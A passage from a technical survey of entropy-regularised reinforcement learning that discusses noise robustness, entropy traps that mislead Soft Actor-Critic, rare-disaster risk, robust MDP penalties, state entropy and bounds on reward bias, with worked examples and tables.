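p > (u₁ − v₁)/u₃ + α(u₂ + log(1/δ))/u₃

so a penalty that is sufficient by this argument grows linearly with the temperature. It also matters when the agent pays the penalty. If it pays only on crashing, 20 steps after the fatal action, then at γ = 0.95 discounting shrinks the penalty to 36% of its size, and the designer has to make it 2.8 times as large.

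Raising the temperature while keeping the penalty fixed eventually makes the agent less safe. In one version of the paper's cliff grid, an agent that falls stays at the bottom and still collects the maximum entropy bonus at every step, worth 27.7α in total at γ = 0.95. As α grows, the penalty becomes negligible beside the bonuses and the policy approaches uniform, so an agent beside the edge steps off a quarter of the time. Ending the episode at failure cuts off the later bonuses, which acts as an extra penalty that grows with α. (With continuous actions the entropy can be negative, and then ending the episode saves the agent a cost.)

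The paper tests the link to noise by training Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) at several fixed temperatures without noise. Each trained policy then takes its most likely action, with uniform random noise of up to ±ε added. In the pendulum task, the agent starts upright and earns more the closer its lean is to 40°, an angle it is too weak to hold. Leaning beyond 90° counts as failure. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that fails when it falls over. The table shows how often the agent avoided failure, averaged over 25 training runs with 100 episodes each.

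| Temperature | Pendulum, ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | Hopper, ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The pendulum's torque ranges from −2 to 2 and the hopper's from −1 to 1, so the noise in the last column for each task is as large as the strongest action. The agent does better because it chooses safer states, not because it behaves randomly, since the tests use only its most likely action. At higher temperatures, it holds the pendulum closer to upright, where it has more room to recover but earns less reward.

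The hopper results are harder to interpret. Higher temperatures produce a slower gait, and some of the trained agents stand still. These agents avoid failure, so they count as successes in the table even though they don't do the task. The results also vary widely between training runs, especially at α = 1. Even so, the paper advises against lowering the temperature during training if robustness to noise matters. G-learning does lower the temperature during training, because its goal is accurate values.

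### A narrow path and a wide dead end

In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang and colleagues argue that the same preference can mislead an agent. Their toy problem has two moves, and each action is a number between −1 and 1. On the first move, a negative number leads to a good state and any other number leads to a bad state. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An ordinary agent goes to the good state and picks an action near zero.

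At α = 1 the two states' soft values, with an integral in place of the sum, are

good: log(0.2·e¹ + 1.8·e⁻²⁰) = −0.609

bad: log(2·e⁻¹) = −0.307

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first-move values are −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad one, as in the paper's appendix, so the soft agent prefers the bad state. The good state gives 2 more in reward, but only a tenth of its actions are acceptable, which reduces entropy by log 10 = 2.30.

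The exact soft policy goes to the bad state 57% of the time and earns an average of −0.15 before discounting, while an ordinary agent earns 1. SAC does worse in practice because it draws its actions from a squashed Gaussian, which has to be very narrow in the good state to avoid the −20, and this lowers the entropy there even further. In the experiment, SAC's average first action settled in the middle of the wrong half. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that improves its policy in small steps and ran here without an entropy bonus, learned the correct half.

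The bad state is the wrong choice only if the agent can control its actions precisely. Suppose noise of up to ±0.3 disturbs every action, as in the pendulum test. An agent that aims for zero in the good state then succeeds a third of the time, for an average reward of −13, while the bad state still gives −1. The bad state is better once the noise exceeds about ±0.11. The toy problem and the pendulum test reward opposite behaviour because only the pendulum test adds noise to the actions.

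### From one trap to any task

Zhang and colleagues generalise the trap with what they call an entropic bifurcation extension. Choose a state s in any task with continuous actions. Before each state s′ that the agent can reach from s, insert a new state with two ranges of actions. Actions in the range A₁ lead on to s′, and actions in A₂ lead to a new dead end. The soft value of the inserted state is

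α log( |A₁| exp(Q₁/α) + |A₂| exp(Q₂/α) )

where |A₁| and |A₂| are the widths of the ranges, Q₁ is the value of continuing and Q₂ is the value of the dead end. By adjusting the widths and the dead end's reward, the designer can give the inserted state any soft value.

For any distribution π over the actions at s, the soft policy matches π if Q(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v. Setting v to the old soft value of s leaves all earlier states unaffected. By Theorem 5.5, an extension can therefore make the soft-optimal policy at s follow any distribution without changing it at the other original states. A further result shows that the reward for continuing can be chosen so that an ordinary agent behaves as before. Applying the extension everywhere makes the soft-optimal policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task, while the best achievable return stays the same.

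The theorem needs a condition that its statement omits. It holds if each action leads to a different state, which is roughly true when a robot's next position depends on the exact torque. The proof gives each action its own value through the states it leads to. If two actions at s earn the same reward and lead to the same next state, they have equal soft values whatever happens later, so the soft policy must give them equal probability.

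The construction also has a price, which depends on the temperature. The soft-optimal policy maximises return plus α times total entropy, so for any other policy π′,

return of π′ − return of the soft-optimal policy ≤ α × (entropy of the soft-optimal policy − entropy of π′)

where both entropies are discounted totals. A trap can cost the agent a lot of reward only by offering a lot of entropy. For a trap with one decision, a dead end that pays G less than the good path attracts the agent only if its acceptable range of actions is more than e^(G/α) times as wide. In the toy problem G is 2, so the ratio has to exceed 7.4 at α = 1, and it is 10. At α = 0.2 the ratio would have to exceed 22,026.

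In long tasks, much less extreme ratios can mislead the agent, because the entropy bonus recurs at every step. At α = 0.2, a dead end that gives the agent ten times as much freedom for five consecutive steps offsets a reward difference of 2. A vehicle that has left the road can keep steering at random for hundreds of steps.

### Driving, flying and balancing on four legs

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC at α = 0.2 with PPO in six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. SAC did worse in three tasks that demand precise control: steering a vehicle along a curve at constant speed, flying a quadrotor along a path by setting each rotor's speed, and controlling the eight joints of a small quadruped robot. SAC learned quickly with a simplified quadrotor controlled only through total thrust and pitch, but it always failed when it had to control all four rotors, a task PPO could still learn.

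To find out why, they trained a second network on SAC's data to predict the same policy's future reward without the entropy bonuses. In one state, the vehicle was about to leave its track. The soft values favoured steering further off it, while the plain values were highest for a small range of actions that braked and steered back. PPO had learned to brake and steer back. In the quadrotor task, the soft values likewise favoured too little thrust when the aircraft needed to climb.

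SAC did better than PPO in the other three tasks: Hopper, balancing a two-link arm, and reaching a goal behind a wall. In the wall task, the agent earns reward for getting closer to the goal, so PPO moved to a spot just in front of the wall and reduced its randomness there. The entropy bonus kept SAC trying actions towards the ends of the wall until it found a way round. An agent that follows inflated values can therefore escape a poor solution, as long as it can recover from the states it tries.

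These comparisons do not isolate the effect of entropy, because SAC and PPO also collect and reuse data differently. The inequality above implies that if SAC's return falls short of PPO's by more than α times the difference in their entropies, the objective alone cannot explain the failure and training must also have gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues report returns but not entropies, so we cannot check this from their results.

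A later paper, *Bridging the Gap* (2026), instead attributes SAC's failures in large-scale simulations of legged robots to poorly calibrated early exploration, incorrect treatment of episodes that end at a time limit, and slow propagation of rewards. It fixes these problems while keeping the entropy bonus. *FlashSAC* (2026) reports that its entropy-regularised agent matches PPO on simpler tasks, including quadruped walking, and clearly beats it on humanoid walking and dexterous manipulation. Entropy therefore does not rule out precise control, although both algorithms adjust the temperature during training.

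### Changing the bonus from state to state

The usual automatic method raises α when the policy's average entropy is below a target and lowers it when the entropy is above. A common target is −1 per action dimension, which corresponds to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.09 by the formula in *FlashSAC*. At any moment, α is the same in every state, whether the agent is on an open road or about to crash.

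Zhang and colleagues developed SAC-AdaEnt, a variant that changes the entropy bonus by state. It learns two sets of action values, one that includes future entropy bonuses and one that doesn't. In each state, it samples several actions and compares their values in the two sets. If the values differ too much, the policy update uses those without the bonuses. They also applied the change to soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy algorithm. The table gives average returns and standard deviations.

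| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

Automatic temperature tuning helped on the vehicle but did worse than a fixed temperature on the other two tasks. AdaEnt improved both algorithms on the vehicle and the quadrotor and made little difference on Hopper. The quadrotor result for SAC is the most convincing, because the returns also became much more consistent. On the vehicle, SAC's gain is about the size of the spread between runs.

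AdaEnt's test for misleading states is crude because it uses cosine similarity, which can stay close to 1 even when two lists of large numbers rank the actions differently. For example, (−100, −101) and (−101, −100) have a similarity of 0.99995, although they rank the two actions in opposite order. Zhang and colleagues present the method only as a check on their explanation, since comparing the two sets of values properly is unrealistic when there are many action dimensions.

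*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) tested a simpler change that drops the bonus from the values in every state and keeps it only in the step that updates the policy. The agent still randomises its current action but no longer seeks out states where it can act randomly later. In the experiments, this version performed at least as well as the full method and was at least as robust. We can apply the same change to the toy problem and calculate how often the agent goes to the bad state.

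| Temperature | Bonus in values and policy update | Bonus in policy update only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 2% |
| 1 | 57% | 12% |
| 2 | 78% | 27% |

Without future bonuses, the agent is less likely to choose the bad state than the good one at all four temperatures. The bad state becomes more likely only above about α = 4.7, where the agent misses the narrow range so often that the good state averages less than −1. The agent would probably still keep some distance from a cliff, because its values account for its own random actions, which sometimes carry it over the edge.

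Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, keep the future bonuses but learn them separately from the rewards. They set the temperature α so that the discounted total entropy along a path meets a fixed budget. They chose a much lower budget for the simulated humanoid and two-legged walker than for the other tasks, because these two easily fall over when they act too randomly. On the humanoid, their agent's average return was 12,542, against 10,829 for the algorithm it builds on, 9,336 for SAC and 6,869 for PPO, so all the maximum-entropy methods beat PPO on this standard benchmark. The policy still maximises reward plus α times future entropy, so a wide dead end could mislead it too if the budget were too high.

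### Rare disasters

A policy with a high average return can also have a small chance of a very bad outcome. A common measure of this risk is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst runs, which make up a fixed share of all runs. Ashlag and colleagues prove that for every temperature, every such share and every number M, there is a task in which the optimal policy with entropy regularisation has a CVaR that is M lower than that of the optimal policy without it. The result holds for both action entropy and state entropy.

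The proof uses a choice between a safe option and a gamble with almost the same average. Suppose the safe option always returns 10, and the gamble returns −990 with probability 1% and about 20.1 otherwise, for an average of 9.99. An ordinary agent always takes the safe option. At α = 1, a difference of 0.01 hardly affects the soft policy, which gambles 49.75% of the time. Its average return falls by 0.005, but the average over its worst 1% of runs drops from 10 to about −488. This drop grows without limit as the gamble's loss gets larger, if its other payoff rises to keep the average the same.

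If the gamble's average were 10.01 instead, the ordinary agent would always gamble, and its worst 1% of runs would average −990. The soft agent would gamble only about half the time and would do better by this measure. Neither objective accounts for the spread of returns, so which agent is safer depends on which option has the slightly higher average. The theorem rules out a general guarantee against rare disasters, but it does not show that entropy usually makes them more likely. An unlimited gap also requires unlimited losses, which are impossible in a task with bounded rewards.

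### Fixing the temperature before the task

Zhang and colleagues, like Ashlag and colleagues, fix the temperature and then build a task around it. They prove that no temperature is safe for every task. A designer, however, is usually given the task and can choose the temperature. Müller and Cayci's exponential bound implies that a low enough temperature makes the soft policy nearly optimal in any finite task. In the toy problem, the odds of choosing the bad state at temperature α are about 9.8·e^(−1.98/α), which gives 1.35 at α = 1 and 0.0005 at α = 0.2. In the gambling example, a temperature of 0.001 brings the average of the worst 1% of runs back to 9.95.

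Multiplying all the toy problem's rewards by 5 has the same effect on the policy as lowering α to 0.2. The original *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) had no separate temperature and controlled randomness through the scale of the rewards. On a simulated four-legged robot, small rewards made the policy nearly uniform, and performance dropped sharply. The best scale differed between tasks, and the paper calls it the only setting that needed tuning. *FastDSAC* (2026), which controls simulated humanoids, starts with temperatures of only 0.001 to 0.01.

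Zhang and colleagues point out that a task designer can restore the trap at any temperature α by multiplying the toy problem's rewards by α. They also show how to restore it by changing only the bad state's reward. At α = 0.2, any reward between 0.54 and 1 makes the bad state more attractive to the agent than the good one. The good state's reward is 1, so the agent loses at most 0.46 by going to the bad state. In a task this short, a trap that works at a low temperature therefore does little damage.

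Lowering α also removes the protection that entropy gives. With noise of ±1, the pendulum agent trained at α = 0.1 avoided failure in only 16% of episodes, while the one trained at α = 0.5 avoided it in all of them. If designers can identify the failure states, they can penalise them more heavily and keep α high. In the toy problem at α = 1, lowering the bad state's reward from −1 to below −1.30 makes the good state more attractive, and at −5 the agent goes to the bad state only 2.5% of the time. A larger penalty for missing the narrow range in the good state would not help, because the soft policy already avoids those actions almost completely. The penalty has to apply to the bad state itself, which is difficult in a task like the vehicle's, where the reward falls gradually with distance from the track and no particular state counts as a failure.

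## The argument that robustness to changed dynamics must be built in

A delivery robot can reach its next stop over a bridge or along a road. The bridge usually leads to a state worth 10, but one crossing in ten ends in a ditch worth 0, so the bridge is worth 9 on average. The road always leads to a state worth 8, so an ordinary agent takes the bridge. If wear could raise the risk of the ditch to three in ten after training, the bridge's average value could fall to 7, and the road has the better worst case.

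With these values, a soft agent takes the bridge 73% of the time at α = 1. Raising the temperature brings that share closer to 50% but never below it, so no temperature makes the agent prefer the road. The entropy bonus depends only on how the agent spreads its choices, not on which route could get worse. Critics of the bonus conclude that the objective needs a separate term to protect against changed dynamics.

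### The impossibility theorem

Ashlag and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Let Ω(π,P) be any term that depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics, such as the entropy of the actions, of the visited states, or of both. Unless Ω is always zero, no uncertainty set of dynamics satisfies

minimum over P̃ in the set of (average reward under P̃) = (average reward under P) + Ω(π,P)

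for every reward function. The set itself may depend on π and P.

To prove this, suppose every action in every state earns the same reward c. The agent's average reward is then c under any dynamics, so the equation becomes c = c + Ω(π,P), and Ω must be zero. Since Ω does not depend on the reward, it is zero for every other reward too.

The KL form of the entropy bonus fails this test. With three actions and α = 0.1, it scores a deterministic policy 0.11 per step lower than a uniform one, although both policies earn c under any dynamics.

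Doubling every reward doubles the damage that any change in the dynamics can do, so the policy with the best worst case stays the same. At a fixed temperature, however, the entropy bonus does not scale with the rewards, so the soft policy approaches the ordinary optimum, here the bridge, as rewards grow. A fixed temperature therefore cannot select the robust policy at every reward scale unless the ordinary optimum is already robust.

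The theorem rules out only a single set that works for all rewards. For one fixed reward, a suitable set often exists, because the set may depend on the policy and can consist of one P̃ under which the policy happens to earn the regularised amount. The theorem also concerns exact equality, so it is consistent with lower bounds such as Eysenbach and Levine's, and with partial protection of the kind the pendulum agents showed when they kept away from the angle at which they would fail.

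### Penalties that depend on the values

Derman and colleagues derive a term that does equal a worst case over dynamics. They start with their penalty for uncertain rewards, which is a reward budget ρ_r times the Euclidean length of the policy, and add to it. In each state, their adversary may now also change the transition probabilities of all the actions together, by amounts whose squares add up to at most ρ_P².

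Changing each P(s′|s,a) by δ(s′,a) changes the expected next value by Σ π(a|s) δ(s′,a) V(s′), summed over actions and next states. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the adversary can push this sum down to −ρ_P‖π(·|s)‖‖V‖ and no further, where ‖x‖ is now the Euclidean length √(Σx²). The worst-case update for a policy is therefore

V(s) ← Σ π(a|s)Q(s,a) − ‖π(·|s)‖ · ( ρ_r + γ ρ_P ‖V‖ )

where Q(s,a) is the reward plus γ times the average next value under the nominal dynamics. Derman and colleagues call such problems "twice regularised" because the penalty depends on both the policy and the values.

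The length ‖π(·|s)‖ is 1 for a deterministic policy and 1/√|A| for a uniform one, so this penalty also favours random actions, but its weight grows with the values. Randomising helps because all the actions in a state share one limit, which makes the uncertainty set s-rectangular. If each state–action pair has its own limit instead, the set is (s,a)-rectangular, the penalty becomes an average over actions, and a deterministic policy is optimal.

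A penalty is appealing because it is fast. On a 5 × 5 grid, Derman and colleagues evaluated one policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty, compared with 54.8 seconds when they solved the adversary's problem at every update. Both methods gave the same values. Ordinary evaluation took 0.008 seconds. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) later extended the method with a version of Q-learning and one for neural networks.

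However, the set contains dynamics that cannot exist, because the altered probabilities need not add up to 1. Take ρ_P = 0.1, leave out the discount, and count only the bridge's two outcomes, worth 10 and 0. The adversary cuts the chance of a safe crossing from 90% to 80% and leaves the chance of the ditch at 10%. The probabilities now add up to 90%, and the penalty is 1. If both outcomes were worth 10, no real change could do any harm, but the penalty would be 1.41, so it fails the constant-reward test.

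*An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls this setting unrealistic and requires the probabilities to add up to 1. The penalty then contains the spread of the values in place of their length. For Euclidean limits, *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) gives the spread as

κ(V) = √( Σ (V(s) − mean of V)² )

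For the bridge, κ is 7.07, so the penalty falls to 0.71. This corresponds to moving 7.1% of the probability from the far bank to the ditch. The spread passes both tests because it is zero when all states are equally good and doubles when all rewards double.

Derman and colleagues' convergence proof also needs ρ_P to meet two conditions that keep it small. The first is that ρ_P stays below (1−γ)/(γ√|S|), which is 0.022 for γ = 0.9 and 25 states. The second, whose meaning they call unclear, is equivalent to requiring that ρ_P not exceed the smallest transition probability in the state. (The condition minimises a weighted sum of the probabilities over non-negative weight vectors of length 1, and the minimum puts all the weight on the smallest probability.) This prevents altered probabilities from becoming negative. In most problems an action can't reach every state in one step, so the smallest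 probability is zero and the second condition allows no uncertainty at all. The two conditions are sufficient for the proof, but the algorithm may well converge without them.

### Soft updates with a worst case inside

Other methods keep the entropy bonus and add the adversary separately. Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, start from a premise opposite to the usual claim, namely that soft policies are sensitive to the transition probabilities. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, their update is

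V(s) ← α log Σ exp( ( r(s,a) + γ · min over P̃ of (average of V(s′) under P̃) ) / α )

When the set includes a ditch risk as high as 30%, the bridge is worth 7 and the road 8. At α = 1, the soft policy takes the bridge 27% of the time instead of 73%.

The update is still a γ-contraction. If two guesses for V differ by at most Δ everywhere, their averages under any P̃ differ by at most Δ, and so do the lowest of those averages. The rest of the argument for the ordinary soft update then applies unchanged. Mai and Jaillet also prove that the order of the agent's maximum and the adversary's minimum can be swapped, so it makes no difference which of them chooses first. Earlier proofs for robust problems relied on linear programming, which the entropy term rules out.

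When the actions in a state share a limit, the adversary has to choose all their transition probabilities together to minimise the sum of exponentials. The proof then requires the set of allowed transition probabilities to be convex and compact. Each update takes more computation but still runs in polynomial time.

The guarantee covers the soft value, which includes future entropy bonuses. The adversary may therefore reduce this value more by steering the agent into a state with few acceptable actions than into one with a lower reward. Subtracting the largest possible total bonus, α log|A|/(1−γ), gives a guarantee for the return alone.

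In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) add the same kind of minimum to Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation (MPO), an algorithm that penalises KL divergence from the agent's previous policy. Their uncertainty set consists of three versions of the simulator, such as a balancing task with three pole lengths. At each update, the agent uses the version that gives the lowest value for the next state.

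Mankowitz and colleagues tested the agents on nine simulated tasks, using three versions of each that the agents had not trained on. The robust agents did better than the non-robust ones in all nine tasks. Both kinds of agent had the KL penalty, so the penalty alone did not produce this robustness. Giving the non-robust agents much more data did not close the gap in the two tasks where the researchers tried it. Robust agents trained without the regularised objective did about as well as those trained with it, or in some cases slightly worse.

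Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, separate the two ingredients in theory. Write J(π) for a policy's worst-case return. In each round, their method maximises the worst case of the return minus α times the discounted KL divergence from the current policy π_i. Call this penalised worst case J_i(π). Then

J(π_{i+1}) ≥ J_i(π_{i+1}) ≥ J_i(π_i) = J(π_i)

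The first step holds because a KL divergence is never negative, the next because π_{i+1} maximises J_i, and the last because a policy has zero divergence from itself. The worst-case return therefore never falls from one round to the next.

Lin and colleagues also prove that the policies converge to an optimal robust policy for the problem without regularisation. Wherever one action is better than another in the limit, the ratio of the better action's probability to the worse one's grows without bound. The randomness disappears, but the protection against changed dynamics remains because it came from the minimum. Their implementation trains several models on a fixed data set and uses the most pessimistic one at each update, so values drop where the data are sparse and the models disagree.

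### A smoothed minimum over next states

In continuous problems, the adversary has infinitely many distributions to choose from. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DR-SAC*, a robust version of Soft Actor-Critic, limit it to a KL ball: for each state and action, KL(P̃‖P) may be at most δ. Duality then reduces the search to a single number β:

lowest average of V(s′) = max over β ≥ 0 of [ −β log( average under P of exp(−V(s′)/β) ) − βδ ]

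For the bridge, δ = 0.154 lets the risk of the ditch rise from 10% to 30%. At the best β, 7.41, the two terms are 8.14 and −1.14, which add up to the worst case of 7.

The term with the logarithm has the same form as a soft value except for its minus signs, which turn a smoothed maximum into a smoothed minimum. The table shows both for the values 10 and 0 with weights of 90% and 10%. The weights are a reference policy's probabilities for two actions in the middle column and nature's probabilities for two next states in the last column.

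| Temperature | Agent chooses: log-sum-exp over actions | Nature chooses: log-sum-exp over next states |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 9.89 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 9.55 | 7.53 |
| 20 | 9.20 | 8.74 |
| Very large | 9.00 | 9.00 |

A wide spread of values across actions is useful because the agent can favour the action worth 10, but the same spread across next states is a danger. An entropy bonus supplies only the operator over actions, so increasing the bonus cannot produce the operator over next states.

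The formula is difficult to use with data because a data set usually contains only one next state for each state and action, and with a single sample the logarithm and exponential cancel. The best β is then 0, the bridge is valued at its plain average of 9, and the pessimism is lost. Cui and colleagues therefore train a generative model that can produce many next states for the same action. They also train one function to supply β for all states and actions instead of solving for each β separately.

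The KL ball also misses some changes, because it excludes any outcome with zero probability under P. The road always led to the same state in training, so its worst case stays at 8 for every δ, even if a landslide is possible. Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, use the Sinkhorn distance, which measures how far probability has to move. A slightly displaced next state then counts as a small change, provided it lies in the support of a distribution the designer chooses beforehand.

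### When robustness is the same as risk aversion

Instead of setting a hard limit, the designer can penalize the adversary by β times the KL divergence. The bridge's value is then −β log(average of exp(−V(s′)/β)), without the −βδ. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) calls such problems soft robust and proves that they are equivalent to risk-sensitive ones, in which the agent takes the dynamics as given but values an uncertain outcome below its average. (Mankowitz and colleagues use "soft-robust" to mean averaging over the models instead of taking the worst.) The equivalence covers a broad class of risk measures, and a hard uncertainty set is the special case where the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside.

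When β is large, the reduction is about the variance of the next value divided by 2β. The bridge's variance is 9, so at β = 20 its reduced value is about 8.78, close to the exact 8.74. The entropy bonus has no such term, which is why it could send an agent into a gamble with a 1% chance of −990. Under the smoothed minimum at β = 20, that gamble is worth about −898, so the agent takes the safe option. Zhang and colleagues also show that a deterministic policy is optimal in their setting, so guarding against changed dynamics does not require random actions.

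But should a known risk count against the bridge? If the designer is certain that the ditch claims exactly one crossing in ten, there is nothing to be robust against. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, handle this by applying the smoothed minimum to models of the environment, weighted by the agent's belief in each. In the notation used here, with ρ as the reference policy, their pessimistic update is

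Q(s,a) = −β log( average over models of exp(−(expected reward plus γV(s′) under the model)/β) )

V(s) = α log Σ ρ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α)

If the agent knows the risk is 10%, the bridge is worth 9 at every β. If it thinks 5% and 15% are equally likely, the bridge is worth 9.5 under the first model and 8.5 under the second, and smoothing over the two models at β = 1 gives 8.88. Smoothing over next states at the same β gave 2.30.

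Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges to a unique solution. As α goes to 0, the agent stops randomising, and β then determines how it handles uncertainty about its models, from ordinary Bayesian planning when β is very large to planning for the worst model when β is near 0. Reversing the sign of β makes the agent optimistic, so it seeks out places where its models disagree. The two temperatures are set separately, and an agent with only the entropy bonus has no β.

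### State entropy and the whole route

Ashlag and colleagues' alternative, state entropy H(d), looks beyond the choice in each state to the visit frequencies d(s). The impossibility theorem applies to state entropy too, so it cannot equal a worst case over dynamics, but it does equal one over rewards. If Δ(s) is the average cut to the agent's reward in state s, and the adversary must satisfy

α log( (1/|S|) Σ exp(Δ(s)/α) ) ≤ ε

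then the lowest average reward per step is the nominal average plus α(H(d) − log|S|) − ε. The proof is the one for the entropy bonus, with states in place of actions.

As Ashlag and colleagues define it, the set depends on the policy, because Δ(s) averages over the agent's own actions. One can remove this dependence by allowing only cuts that are the same for every action in a state, and the minimum does not change. The adversary's best cut is α log(|S|d(s)) + ε, so it cuts most where the agent spends the most time. (The published formula for the worst-case reward again lacks a constant, here α log|S|.)

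Two robots are in a yard with two equally good routes of 100 squares each. One always goes left. The other tosses a coin at the start and then follows the chosen route without further randomness. At α = 1 and ε = 0, the adversary can lower the reward of the robot that always goes left by 0.693 per step, by cutting the rewards on the left and raising them on the right. It can't lower the reward of the robot that tosses a coin, which visits all 200 squares equally often.

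An entropy bonus on actions barely distinguishes the two. The coin toss adds 0.693 once per trip, or 0.007 per step, and less per step on longer routes. A robot can collect a far larger bonus by randomizing its moves slightly at every square of the left-hand route, but this doesn't keep the right-hand route in use.

Ashlag and colleagues describe the difference by what the adversary needs to know. For the entropy bonus, the worst cut to an action's reward depends only on π(a|s), so the adversary needs only local information about each state. For state entropy, the worst cut depends on d(s), which reflects the whole route. State entropy therefore suits concentrated changes. Suppose α = 0.1 and the reward in one of the 200 squares drops by 0.4 for every action. The set for state entropy includes this change at a budget of 0.024, while the state-by-state set for the entropy bonus includes it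 only at a budget of 0.4, because spreading choices among equally affected actions does not help.

Ashlag and colleagues' lower bound for changed dynamics rises with state entropy, and it is also higher for the coin-tossing robot. If a change makes the left-hand route harder to follow, so that this robot spends a quarter of its time there instead of half, the ratios d/d̃ are 2 on the left and 2/3 on the right. This requires a budget of ε = log(4/3) = 0.288 at α = 1. The robot's guarantee is then 0.75 times the exponential of its average log reward. With the same budget, the guarantee for the robot that always goes left is 0.375 times that amount.

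The bound does not cover a wall that completely closes the left-hand route. Ashlag and colleagues use obstacles of this kind in their experiments, so support for state entropy in those cases has to come from the simpler argument that a robot using both routes will sometimes take the open one.

State entropy is also harder to measure than action entropy. An agent can compute the entropy of its actions directly from its policy, but it has to estimate d from complete runs. With a standard estimator, the error shrinks like n^(−1/D) for n runs and D state dimensions. When D = 10, halving this error takes about a thousand times as many runs, while halving the error in the average return takes four times as many. Designers can reduce D by measuring the entropy of only a few features of the state.

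An estimate from too few runs can reward the wrong behaviour. Any single run of the coin-tossing robot covers 100 squares, the same as a run of the robot that always goes left, so an estimate from one run scores the two robots equally. The robot that visits the most squares in a single run scores highest. Ashlag and colleagues illustrate this with a 2 × 6 grid, where the best policy by that measure always takes the longest path to the goal.

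## How much reward bias a soft policy can absorb

The duality for rewards gives a lower bound on an agent's return when the true reward lies in the entropy bonus's uncertainty set, but it doesn't show how much the agent's choices change when the reward is wrong. To find out, suppose the training reward differs from the true one by at most b for every state and action.

### How far a bounded bias moves values and policies

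Let D be the largest difference between the soft Q-values under the two rewards. The soft update is a γ-contraction, so it passes on at most γD of this difference, and the rewards themselves add at most b. Hence D ≤ b + γD, or

D ≤ b/(1−γ)

Ordinary value iteration has the same bound, because its update is also a γ-contraction. The error in the value reaches this bound, b/(1 − γ), in a loop where every reward is too high by b. At γ = 0.99, a bias of 0.1 per step can therefore shift a value by 10.

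Every policy's return also shifts by at most b/(1−γ), so the policy that is best for the training reward loses at most 2b/(1−γ) on the true reward. This holds for ordinary and soft agents, each measured on its own objective. If we count only reward, the soft agent's bound is larger by α log|A|/(1−γ), the most it can lose by acting randomly.

What softness adds is continuity. The formula for the soft policy gives the log-odds between two actions:

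log( π(a|s)/π(a′|s) ) = ( Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) )/α

A reward bias of at most b moves each Q-value by at most b/(1−γ), so the log-odds between two actions move by at most 2b/(α(1−γ)). An ordinary agent has no such limit. In a single choice between actions worth 1.00 and 0.99, adding 0.02 to the second makes the ordinary agent switch completely. A soft agent at α = 0.1 picks the first action 52.5% of the time before the change and 47.5% after it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves in general that the soft-optimal policy is unique and changes by at most a constant times the change in the reward. The ordinary agent loses only 0.01 of true reward by switching, because in a single choice a small bias can reverse the order only of actions that are nearly equal.

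Mai and Jaillet bound the change in the probabilities themselves. Their error comes from solving the adversary's problem over the dynamics only approximately, but the argument works for any error in the Q-values. If no Q-value is wrong by more than δ, each exponential changes by a factor of at most exp(δ/α), and so does their sum. Hence no probability changes by more than

exp(2δ/α) − 1

For reward bias, δ is b/(1−γ). With b = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the bound is 6.4, which is useless for a probability, which can't exceed 1. Working from the log-odds gives a sharper limit of tanh(δ/(2α)), or 0.46 here.

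To keep the same bias from moving any probability by more than five percentage points, the sharper limit requires α = 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, soft Q-values in the same state differ by at most 10, so at this temperature no action can be more than 2.7 times as likely as another. The temperature divides the effects of the bias and the true reward by the same number.

These bounds can also be far too pessimistic. Potential-based shaping, however large, changes every Q-value in a state by the same amount, so it does not change the log-odds between actions. We can therefore remove any shaping from the error before measuring b. Liu and colleagues prove that, for entropy and KL penalties, the regularised objective still gives the exact worst case after the shaping is removed from the training reward. The proof assumes that the true reward lies within the budget.

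### A reward that favours the wrong action

A large enough bias can reverse the order of the actions. For example, if two actions have true rewards of 1 and 0, and the training reward adds 2 to the worse one, the agent trains on rewards of 1 and 2.

| Temperature | Right action, correct reward | Right action, biased reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |

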